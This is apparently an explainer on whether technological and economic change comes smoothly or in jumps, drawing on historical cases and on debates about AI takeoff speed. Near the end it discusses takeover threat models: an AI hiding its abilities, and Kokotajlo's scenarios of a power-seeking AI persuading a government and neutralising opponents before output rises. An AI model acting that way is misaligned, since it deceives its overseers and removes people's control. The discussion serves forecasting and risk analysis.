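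### Speed gains that waited for range

Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't raise the speed of crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if the Flyer had had the range to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. Even that overstates its lead, since it compares the Flyer's top speed with a liner's average. By 1919 planes had become far faster, so when their range finally reached 1,600 miles, the speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped by sixteen years' worth of gains at once.

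The first intercontinental ballistic missile, the Soviet R-7, jumped for a similar reason, and in this case one can calculate roughly how large the jump had to be. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight like a thrown stone, so it can go further only by going faster. If we ignore the air and the curve of the Earth, the throw that needs the least energy to cover a distance R crosses the ground at a speed of

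√(g × R ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. For a distance of 1,600 miles, or 2,575 kilometres, this comes to about 3,550 metres per second, or 6,900 knots. Grace's own rough figure is 7,000. The fastest plane in the study's series up to then had crossed at 288 knots. So the first ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic was bound to beat the record more than twentyfold, however gradually rockets had improved. Missiles cut the time a weapon needed to get from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

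This jump wasn't inevitable, because planes might have improved as fast as rockets. But Grace points out that people could have predicted it. Forecasters who plotted the speed of rockets would have seen it climbing faster than the speed of planes, and could have worked out what would happen once rockets had the range. They would have had no warning if they had plotted only the record for crossing the Atlantic. Gradual progress in the underlying technology helps people anticipate a jump only if they track the right quantity and know about the threshold.

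### A ship that nobody needed

Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry passengers to the Far East, and as far as Grace could tell, it was built because he thought it would be good. The route never had enough traffic, the cargo holds apparently never filled, and the owners sold the ship after years of losses. It later laid the second transatlantic cable. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

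The argument for gradual progress depends on people pursuing profitable steps in order, and Brunel skipped several steps that nobody had shown to be profitable. A determined person with investors can do that. But the *Great Eastern* was a leap in size but not in usefulness, and it changed the shipping business little. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in 1918, was a little like this. Its shells were small, its barrel kept wearing out, and it could reliably hit nothing smaller than a city. It was meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

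The size of Brunel's leap also depends heavily on the choice of curve. AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in warship size. But warship growth had been accelerating, roughly along a hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only about 11 or 13 years early, depending on whether size is measured by displacement or cargo capacity. The warship data also contain more than a dozen jumps of over ten years if the trend is treated as linear or exponential, but none if it is treated as hyperbolic.

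So the study's preference for simple curves can inflate the jumps in an accelerating trend. A hyperbolic curve can hide them, because just before its limit date it rises so steeply that hardly anything could count as a jump. The *Great Eastern* could not have been much more than 13 years early, because the curve had only about that long left before its limit date. The curve would also have been a terrible guide to the ships of the 1870s, so a curve that makes a past leap look ordinary may be no use for forecasting.

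### Famous inventions without a robust jump

Penicillin is perhaps the most surprising absence from the list. AI Impacts looked at its effect on syphilis, one of its important early uses, and found no jump of even ten years' progress in American cases or deaths. Deaths fell a great deal around that time, but they fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Doctors already had an effective drug, and penicillin doesn't appear to have worked much better for patients who took the treatment, though more people probably took it because it was much less unpleasant. The older drug had replaced mercury, and doctors had also recently started treating syphilis by deliberately infecting patients with malaria.

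That result is narrow. The researchers made only a tentative survey of the medical literature, and penicillin might have caused a jump in one of the other infections it cures, which they didn't look at. They did find that a famous drug can arrive during a rapid improvement and continue it.

Eli Whitney invented his cotton gin, a machine for removing the seeds from cotton, in 1793. AI Impacts estimates that it put the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the older data are too sparse for the jump to count as robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be over a thousand years ahead of the trend, probably because nobody recorded the machines that came before them. American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before Whitney's gin and continued at much the same pace afterwards.

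The printing press is less clear-cut. Book production in western Europe doubled every 104 years before it and every 43 years after. The study measures a jump of more than a century at that point, but its figures for books come only every fifty or a hundred years, and jumps of similar size appear in nearby centuries that had no event as famous. The price of books also fell sharply, though it had apparently fallen about as much not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The lack of a robust jump here mostly reflects poor data, so people who think printing was a sudden break can reasonably keep thinking so.

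### A survey of fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had independently studied the history of ship sizes and round-the-world travel times in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, tried to avoid the selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. They range from aviation and nuclear weapons to condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. Sempere read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous.

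Of the 50 technologies, 19 probably had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. Sempere called 12 of the jumps big, which gives a base rate of 24%. The 12 were aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, cars, transistors and PCR (a method of copying DNA). Sempere guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust jump, in line with the 32% in that study. That would be about 4 of the 50, or 8%.

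Sempere also estimated a yearly rate. Among technologies that had a big jump, excluding printing, the jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. This suggests that a technology that will jump at some point has roughly a 1% chance of doing so each year. Multiplying that by the 8%, rounded up to 10%, gives about 0.1% per year for technologies in general.

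That is the same rate as AI Impacts found, but differences between the two studies make the agreement less reassuring. AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends with sudden jumps and Sempere didn't, so we would expect Sempere's rate to be lower. AI Impacts also counted trends, each in a single measure, while Sempere counted technologies such as aviation, which can be measured in many ways.

A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the 8% might be too high. The 32% applied to candidates that had already been filtered, since someone had to suggest each one and it had to look promising after a quick check. AI Impacts had examined eight of Sempere's 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausibly big jumps, and the group had found jumps in three, all of them large and robust. Three out of seven is 43%, which by itself would raise Sempere's estimate slightly, to about 5 in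 50. But the researcher pointed out that many of the 50 entries are broad fields. Robotics, for example, contains dozens of technologies and counts as having jumped if any one of them did, so the rate for a single technology should be lower.

Sempere tested this by sorting the list into broad and narrow entries. Big jumps made up 24% of each group, but with only 21 broad entries and 29 narrow ones, the test could easily have missed a real difference. It also isn't obvious which figure suits AI. Sempere thought AI might well be a broad field, but that many jumps within it would hardly matter. A sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer seems much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

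The 24% depends heavily on one person's judgement, and some of the 12 big jumps look doubtful. For example, the type of transistor Sempere had in mind, the MOSFET, was at first slower and less reliable than the type it eventually replaced. The amount of computing a dollar could buy grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention.

### Can hindsight make anything look continuous?

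One commenter on Sempere's survey thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous change was almost completely useless for thinking about AI risk, because people with enough old documents and variables to choose from can show that practically anything was continuous. The count of coronavirus cases followed a smooth line, and so, on some measure, did the Industrial Revolution. A smooth trend doesn't help much if the few specialists who were tracking it didn't know at the time what it would lead to.

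The commenter suggested asking whether change was sudden for other large groups that had to react to it, such as whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs or for Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. European shipbuilders had improved their ships over centuries, but the Aztecs saw none of that before the Spanish landed in 1519, and their empire fell two years later. The Tokugawa government had restricted contact with the West for more than two centuries when American steam warships arrived in 1853.

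A commenter in another discussion of gradualism pointed out that if the claim is only that every invention continues a past trend on some measure, nothing could refute it. Even if an AI improved itself into a superintelligence overnight, someone could still draw a curve and say there had been no discontinuity.

Sempere replied that the survey hadn't explained jumps away like this. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each somewhat better than the one before, but Sempere still counted it as a big discontinuity. Radar also passes the commenter's own test, because it made German submarines much less effective. If hindsight does hide some jumps, 12 out of 50 is too low a count.

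Someone who thought 24% was a fairly reasonable figure later offered a better defence of gradualism in a reply to Sempere. They argued that competition uses up the easy large gains only on measures that people were trying to improve. Nobody was trying to maximise the amount of petroleum the world used, so a sudden rise in it is weak evidence against gradualism. A fairer question is whether people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances jumped. On this view, gradualists can't pick a measure just because it looks smooth, and a jump on a measure that many people were working hard to improve counts against their theory. AI Impacts made a similar restriction when it said that jumps of more than about ten years seem rare on "natural and desirable metrics".

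The 38 trends give this reply some support. AI Impacts separated measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well it does its main job, such as the cotton that one worker can clean in a day. Of the 16 trends in product features, 13 had a discontinuity and 11 had a large one. Of the 6 trends in product performance, 2 had a discontinuity and none had a large one. The samples are small, and jumps in features are easier to find because features are easier to measure.

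Transatlantic travel is a problem for gradualists even under this test. Shipping companies had competed on speed for about eighty years, with the Blue Riband going to the fastest liner, and a converted bomber still beat them by a factor of four. A gradualist could answer that planes didn't offer regular passenger service across the Atlantic until 1939, so the speed available to an ordinary traveller rose later and less abruptly. That may be the better measure, but the test works only if people choose the measure before they know the result, and switching after seeing the jump is what the first commenter complained about.

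It also doesn't resolve the question about the Aztecs. Shipbuilders were certainly striving to improve their ships, and the prior would have worked well enough for a forecaster in Seville, but one in the Aztec capital had no trend to extrapolate.

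## How quickly do inventions change the economy?

Alcock and Brown flew the Atlantic in 1919, but passengers waited another twenty years for a regular service. The wait has usually been longer for the inventions that have mattered most to whole economies. Economists call steam power, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies, because they have many uses, keep improving for decades, and gain value as people invent other things to go with them. If AI is one of these, even a sudden leap in its abilities might take a long time to affect the economy, so gradualists could be right about AI's economic effects even if they are wrong about how the technology advances.

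### Steam took about eighty years

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam added to the yearly growth of British output per worker.

| Period | Steam's contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

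Crafts used growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. He counted two gains from steam: workers had more steam power to use, and each unit of it became cheaper. Between 1850 and 1870, the engines in mines and mills provided 5.2% more horsepower per worker each year and accounted for about 1.2% of national income, so the first gain was 1.2% of 5.2%, or 0.06 percentage points a year. Cheaper power saved 1.2% of national income over the twenty years, which is also 0.06 points a year. Railways added 0.26 points, for a total of 0.38.

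Early steam engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. A textile mill paid about £20 a year for each horsepower of steam in 1800 and still paid that in 1830, so water remained the better choice in many trades. Steam did not match water power until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. Engineers then built affordable boilers that could hold high pressure, and by 1870 a horsepower cost £8 a year. Even then, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power.

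Crafts puts the delay between Watt's engine and its main effect at about 80 years, though in the abstract of the journal version (2004) he puts the peak at about a hundred. His figures leave out indirect effects, such as factories clustering in cities because they no longer needed a river, but he thinks most of those came after 1850 too.

Later technologies have raised growth sooner. Electricity gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Computers and telecommunications were already adding 0.68 points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam did at its peak. Economists at the time wondered why computers were having so little effect, but Crafts suggests they expected too much. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to assume that AI will need 40 years.

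### Factories had to be rebuilt

The economic historian Paul David published the best-known study of such a delay, on electric power, in 1990. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes his comparison of electric power with computing. Edison and Swan had a light bulb in 1879, and Edison had power stations in New York and London in 1881. An observer in 1900 was about as far from those breakthroughs as David was from the first memory chips and microprocessors. Electric lighting and electric motors each took until the 1920s to reach half of their markets. Steam engines still provided around 80% of the power to drive machinery at the turn of the century, according to Devine (1983), and electric motors provided about 78% by 1929.

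*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains why factory owners waited to electrify. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors often used them to turn sections of the same shafts, which changed little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Engineers could then put a factory on one floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and shut down one department without stopping the rest. But this required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still ran well had little reason to scrap it.

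This changed because large regional power companies brought down the price of electricity after about 1914 and firms invested heavily in new factories in the 1920s. For three decades, American manufacturers' output relative to the labour and capital they used had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

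Electricity wasn't the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers became choosier about whom they hired and keener to keep them. David and Wright think electrification and these changes in the labor market reinforced each other. They call the surge in productivity a "remarkable discontinuity", although strictly it was a change in growth rate. It is still a problem for anyone who expects slow adoption to produce gradual gains, because factories adopted electric motors over forty years and most of the gain in productivity came in the last ten.

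### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people and institutions will absorb as they absorbed other normal technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. As these examples show, they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

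Narayanan separates stages that people often treat as one. His slides give large language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product built on them. Early adopters then use the product for small things, such as making simple apps, and only later do people change how they live and work to suit it. Each stage has its own speed limits, which come from safety, how organisations work, and laws and norms.

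Suppose a company trains a model that reads X-rays better than any radiologist. Somebody has to turn it into a product that works with a hospital's records and show regulators that it's safe. The hospital has to decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes and what the radiologists will do instead. A better model would shorten a few of these steps, but most would take as long as before.

Narayanan and Kapoor have updated the argument several times in 2026. In May, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they restated the speed limits but added that, while these protect workers from sudden mass unemployment, they don't protect anybody from attackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They argue that the risk from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society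 prepares.

In July, Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named self-improving AI as a possible cause of one. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) to announce a research organisation that will study the bottlenecks. They call advanced AI transformative, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI. They describe the opposing view as the belief that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks.

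So the two camps disagree less than the word "normal" suggests. The history of steam and electricity is good evidence about how fast people reorganise their work around a tool, but much weaker evidence about a technology that could do the reorganising itself. Some of the delay in electrification came from owners waiting for old factories to wear out, which a new firm wouldn't have to do. If AI could design, staff and run new firms, their owners wouldn't need to persuade existing firms to change, though they would still need permits, customers and, in many industries, buildings.

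### Why the Industrial Revolution looks smooth

Crafts's paper shows British growth speeding up during the Industrial Revolution. Output grew by 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, by 1.7% from 1780 to 1831, and by 2.4% from 1831 to 1873. At the first rate output doubles in about 116 years, and at the last in 29. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, however, Alexander jokes that no Industrial Revolution is visible on a chart of British GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces in a year), only a nice smooth exponential curve. He uses the chart to illustrate Christiano's view that big changes build up gradually.

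Here is what those rates imply if output in 1780 is set at 100.

| Year | Output at the estimated rates | Output if growth had stayed at 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 100 | 100 |
| 1831 | 236 | 136 |
| 1873 | 640 | 174 |

Output never jumped. Even if growth had switched from 0.6% to 1.7% overnight, output a year later would have been less than two years ahead of the old trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. Fifty years later, output was at a level that the old trend would not have reached until about 1924.

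This is hard to see on the chart because an exponential curve looks nearly flat at first and steep later, even if its growth rate never changes. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, steady growth makes a straight line, but the British line bends upwards. From 1780, forecasters who assumed each year that the next would be much the same would have done well for a century, but a forecaster in 1780 who used the same assumption to predict 1873 would have been wrong by a factor of almost four.

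### Has growth been speeding up for millennia?

Some people think the Industrial Revolution was one step in a much longer acceleration. Hanson divides economic history into growth modes, each with a roughly steady rate. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. He extrapolates from these changes to a possible next mode in which the economy doubles every few days or weeks, as the economist David Roodman describes in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*

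Others see a continuous curve. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, in which growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the world economy. The usual explanation is a feedback loop: more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. Roodman writes the pattern as

g = s × y^B

where g is the growth rate, y is the size of the economy, and s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, it is hyperbolic in the strict sense. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. At that value each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling took 100 years, the next would take 68 and the one after that 47, and infinitely many would fit into about 315 years. So any B above 0 implies infinite output at some date if the pattern continues.

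Predicted dates for infinite growth have a poor record. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Roodman recounts how, in 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They evidently chose the day as a joke. When it came last month, a little over eight billion people were alive. The feedback loop between output and population had weakened because people in richer countries chose to have fewer children. Those who expect growth to accelerate again think AI could restore the loop, since firms could spend their extra output on more AI researchers.

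In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that the long acceleration may not have happened. He found that most figures for growth before modern times are extremely unreliable. As far as he can tell, the population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in the economist Michael Kremer's influential 1993 paper come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Estimates based on archaeological remains don't clearly show a long acceleration either. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition explains the evidence at least as well as an acceleration over thousands of years.

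Christiano accepted the main criticism of the data. Growth appears to have been faster between AD 1 and 1500 than before, but that difference could disappear if the population estimate for AD 1 is off by a factor of 1.5, and the real error may be larger. He thought this left people relying mostly on their priors, and his favoured continuous acceleration. A model with three separate exponentials needs more parameters than a single curve, and it fits badly after 1500, the period with the best data. Garfinkel answered that growth in each earlier era may have been irregular with a rough upper limit, which neither model describes. *A note on historical economic growth*, another response to Garfinkel, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

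Roodman's test gives Garfinkel some support. When he fitted his model to world output up to 1700, it implied about a one in ten chance of the level reached by 1820, so growth may well have come in episodes. But he pointed out that episodic growth wouldn't rule out another explosion, since Hanson's episodes lead to an even more dramatic forecast.

The continuity prior can't settle this, because there is more than one trend to continue. Someone who extends the growth of the past fifty years expects about 3% a year, while someone who extends Roodman's curve expects the growth rate to keep rising, and both can claim to assume no break with the past. The shorter trend has much better data, which is a good reason to prefer it for the next few years but a weaker one for the next century.

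### The economy in late 2026

So far AI has had little visible effect on overall growth. The writer Derek Thompson, whose argument Narayanan and Kapoor summarise in their May essay, points to average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In September, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) wrote in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that AI was "still a rounding error in everyday life". He had just taken a few weeks off for a wedding, when it would have been easy not to think about AI at all.

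The revenue of AI companies looks more dramatic. One estimate from a 2026 online discussion puts it at about 0.4% of American GDP and growing roughly threefold each year. Three more years at that pace would take it past 10% of today's GDP. But revenue differs from contribution to output, because some of it comes from customers abroad and some goes straight to chipmakers and power companies. On the other hand, a programmer who pays $200 a month for an AI tool may get far more than $200 of value from it.

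Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. The economist Diane Coyle's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) describes three scenarios from the AI company Anthropic, in which GDP grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. At those rates an economy doubles in about 29, 13 and 5 years. In the last scenario, unemployment reaches 12%. Coyle objects that studies like this estimate how much more people could produce but rarely address what they would want the extra output for.

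Christiano's test is whether world output will double over four years before it doubles in one. The test is undecided because neither doubling has happened, and the world economy is still growing at close to its usual 3% a year. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario, if it applied to the whole world, would fall just short of doubling output in four years.

But if output started growing by 19% a year now, the four-year doubling would not finish until the end of 2030. It could finish sooner if the four years included some earlier, ordinary growth, but growth in the remaining years would have to be faster. For output to double between late 2024 and late 2028, it would have to grow by about 37% a year from now on. So anyone who expects AI to transform or destroy the world before 2029, without growth like that beforehand, is predicting a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even if AI itself improves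 smoothly.

### A point for Yudkowsky?

In 2026 a contributor to an online forum on AI risk argued that events were fitting Yudkowsky's view. In the contributor's view, someone from 2021 who saw today's coding agents, and learned that any business could buy them, would be surprised at how little had changed. The contributor borrowed the slogan "nothing ever happens" from prediction-market bettors. On this view, life will look fairly normal to most people until superintelligence arrives, and then it will change suddenly. That would undermine AI safety plans that rely on earlier AI systems changing the world in useful ways first.

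Yudkowsky had expected something like this. By Alexander's account, he thinks the world could end before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars, because regulators can delay the cars but not an AI catastrophe. A dangerous AI that hid its abilities would also make growth look disappointing in the meantime.

One respondent thought the revenue figures instead favored Christiano. They believed Yudkowsky's view implied much lower revenue than AI companies already have, while Christiano seemed to have expected AI to bring in more than $10 trillion a year before any system could easily take over the world. The respondent considered that unlikely, and believed Christiano now did too, but thought revenue would probably pass $1 trillion before then. That would be proportionally closer to Christiano's figure if, for example, Yudkowsky's view implied $10 billion, since $1 trillion is a hundred times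 that amount but a tenth of $10 trillion. The comparison depends heavily on the figure for Yudkowsky, and he has not committed to one.

Others disagreed about the slogan. One person read it as "nothing ever happens relative to baseline trends", which sounded closer to gradualism than to Yudkowsky's view. Another answered that if the baseline trends continue, they lead to an extremely dramatic outcome within about a decade. The original contributor replied that the gap between AI's abilities and its effects was surprising. If people in 2021 had known how good AI would be by now, they said, those people would have expected Christiano's test to be settled already, or nearly so.

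This is a fair criticism of Christiano's expectation that AI would transform the economy as it became powerful. It gives Yudkowsky less support, because Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted highly capable AI with modest economic effects, and they don't expect a sudden end to follow. Modest effects so far are consistent with both explanations. Christiano's pattern could also still appear later, since revenue that triples each year can go from looking small to looking enormous in a short time.

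### Could people lose control before GDP moves?

Years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo argued that GDP is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Better AI leads to both that point and faster growth, but they may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. Firms have to design products, build factories and replace competitors to speed up the world economy. A power-seeking AI might only need to persuade a government to ignore its critics.

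An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might consider it a cheap adviser. Governments could also keep their best AI secret, in which case it would add almost nothing to economic output while changing who holds power.

Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which the output test would be falsely reassuring. A government takes over the country's large computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI is poor at handling objects but good at predicting people, and it soon neutralises its opponents. The economy then speeds up slowly because the AI is so expensive to run, and output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The output test would count this as a slow takeoff, although people lost control near the beginning.

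The test can also fail in the opposite direction. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, weaker AI is very profitable, many companies are building it, and small disasters have already alarmed everyone. But robots and self-driving cars take years to spread, and by the time they do, AI research has advanced much further. Growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period of growth around 30%. By Christiano's test, this takeoff would be fast, yet people had many of the warnings they hope to get from a slow one. Kokotajlo would rather ask whether there are such warnings, whether many different developers have powerful AI, and whether people are taking the danger seriously.

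His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled much of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. Yet world output had barely left its ancient trend, and its growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He argued that if AI is like the Industrial Revolution but faster, the equivalent of these conquests could come before anything shows up in GDP.

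A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by then in what is now the United Kingdom, where the population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% from 1500 to 1700. Even the first rate was fast for its time. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied about 4,000 times, whereas standard estimates suggest about 50. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading country is a better measure than world output, and said the example supported him less than he had thought. He still thought the point of no return could come first. The British figures are striking in hindsight, but a sultan in the East Indies at the time would have learned more from the number of ships in his harbour.

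## When do natural systems and societies change suddenly?

Scientists adopted a continuity prior long before forecasters did. In *Principles of Geology*, whose first volume appeared in 1830, Charles Lyell argued that forces still at work today, such as rain, rivers and volcanoes, had shaped the Earth's surface over an immense time. Many geologists had attributed mountain ranges and vanished species to great catastrophes. Charles Darwin took Lyell's first volume on the voyage of the *Beagle* and later applied the same idea to living things. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he described natural selection as "silently and insensibly working" on slight variations and repeated an old maxim that nature makes no leaps. The day before the book came out, his ally Thomas Huxley warned him that he had taken on an unnecessary difficulty by accepting the maxim so completely.

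### What "sudden" means in the fossil record

Darwin's theory seemed to require countless intermediate forms, but palaeontologists mostly found species that appeared abruptly, changed little and then vanished. Darwin attributed this to gaps in the fossil record. In 1972 Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed that the pattern was largely real. In their theory, punctuated equilibrium, a species stays much the same for most of its existence, and most evolutionary change happens in short bursts when one species splits into two.

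A burst of evolution that looks sudden in the fossil record can last tens of thousands of years. A sea snail that breeds once a year could double in weight over 20,000 years if each generation were only about 0.0035% heavier than the last, a difference nobody could notice. If mud settles on the seabed at a centimetre every thousand years, the whole change fits within 20 centimetres of rock. If the snail then stays the same for four million years, that period fills another 40 metres, and to a geologist one kind of snail appears to replace another almost at once.

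Punctuated equilibrium contradicts the idea that evolution proceeds at a steady rate, but it doesn't require a large change between parent and offspring. In the terms used for technology, it describes changes in growth rate. The evidence for long stability is fairly good. The palaeontologist Gene Hunt analysed more than 250 fossil sequences in 2007 and found that only about 5% showed a sustained trend in one direction. The rest were divided about equally between random wandering and little change. The claim that most change happens when species split is more disputed.

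The end of the dinosaurs, when roughly three-quarters of all species died out, is a harder case for Lyell. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists reported that a thin layer of clay from the end of the Cretaceous period, 66 million years ago, held far more iridium than the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across had struck the Earth. Many palaeontologists preferred slower causes. In 1991 geologists identified a crater of about the right age, some 180 kilometres wide, buried under the coast of Mexico.

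Trends in the number or size of dinosaurs would not have helped anyone predict the asteroid impact that killed them. Observations through a good telescope might have, and astronomers now track most of the nearby asteroids large enough to cause a global disaster.

### How slow pressure causes abrupt change

The asteroid came from outside the system it disrupted. Many other systems change suddenly under pressure that builds slowly and steadily. Along some faults in the Earth's crust, friction locks the rocks where two plates meet, while farther away the plates keep moving past each other at a steady rate of about 4 centimetres a year. The rocks near the fault bend, and the strain grows for perhaps a century. When friction can no longer hold them, the two sides slip by 4 metres, often in less than a minute.

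Shallow lakes can change abruptly because of feedback. Water plants hold down the mud, which keeps the water clear, which gives the plants light. Fertiliser from nearby fields feeds algae that cloud the water. The plants cope with this for years, but once too little light reaches them they die, the mud comes loose, and the lake turns murky and stays murky. A standard toy equation for this kind of change is

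h = x³ − x

where h is the outside pressure and x is the state in which the system settles. Here is what happens to a system that starts at x = −1 as the pressure slowly rises.

| Pressure (h) | Where the system settles (x) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 |
| 0.39 | +1.16 |
| 0.50 | +1.19 |

At a pressure of about 0.385, the resting point that the system has been following disappears, and the system moves to the only one left. Reducing the pressure to 0.38 doesn't move the system back. The pressure has to fall below −0.385, which is why cutting fertiliser to its earlier level often fails to clear a lake. As the threshold approaches, x becomes more sensitive to pressure, which gives a little warning. Ecologists look for signs like this, but random variation in real lakes often hides them.

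### A riot that depends on one person

Crowds can have thresholds as well. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99.

The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, and two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2 to join. The riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

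If somebody whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet the number of rioters falls from 100 to one. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would surely report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

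He also gives a general rule. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is no higher than x, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the riot stops growing when r(t + 1) equals r(t). Granovetter applied this to a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds are close together, few people start rioting without encouragement and the riot dies out. As the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the thresholds are) increases, the final number of rioters creeps up to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2 it jumps to nearly 100.

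Working through the rule for standard deviations just below and just above that point gives these numbers.

| Step | Rioters if the standard deviation is 12 | Rioters if it is 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 4 | 23 |
| 10 | 4 | 45 |
| 11 | 4 | 94 |

After one step, an observer could hardly tell the two crowds apart. The larger riot then grows slowly for several steps before it accelerates, so people in the square get a little warning.

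The evenly spaced crowd is a very fragile example. Granovetter calculated what would happen if crowds of 100 formed at random in a city where thresholds were evenly spread. About 37% of the crowds would contain nobody with a threshold of 0. Another 14% would have exactly one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of the crowds would produce at most one rioter, even though all the crowds came from the same city.

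Real people are also less consistent than the model assumes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the crowd more predictable. For example, if anybody in the crowd that stopped at one rioter joins on a whim, there are two rioters, the people with threshold 2 follow, and the riot spreads to everyone. A single missing person then matters much less, and the outcome depends more on how many people are willing to riot.

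### Why 1989 was a surprise

Granovetter's observer could at least try asking people about their thresholds. Under a dictatorship, many would lie. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification and uses it to explain why some revolutions surprise almost everyone. (He leaves out coups, in which one set of leaders replaces another without mass participation.)

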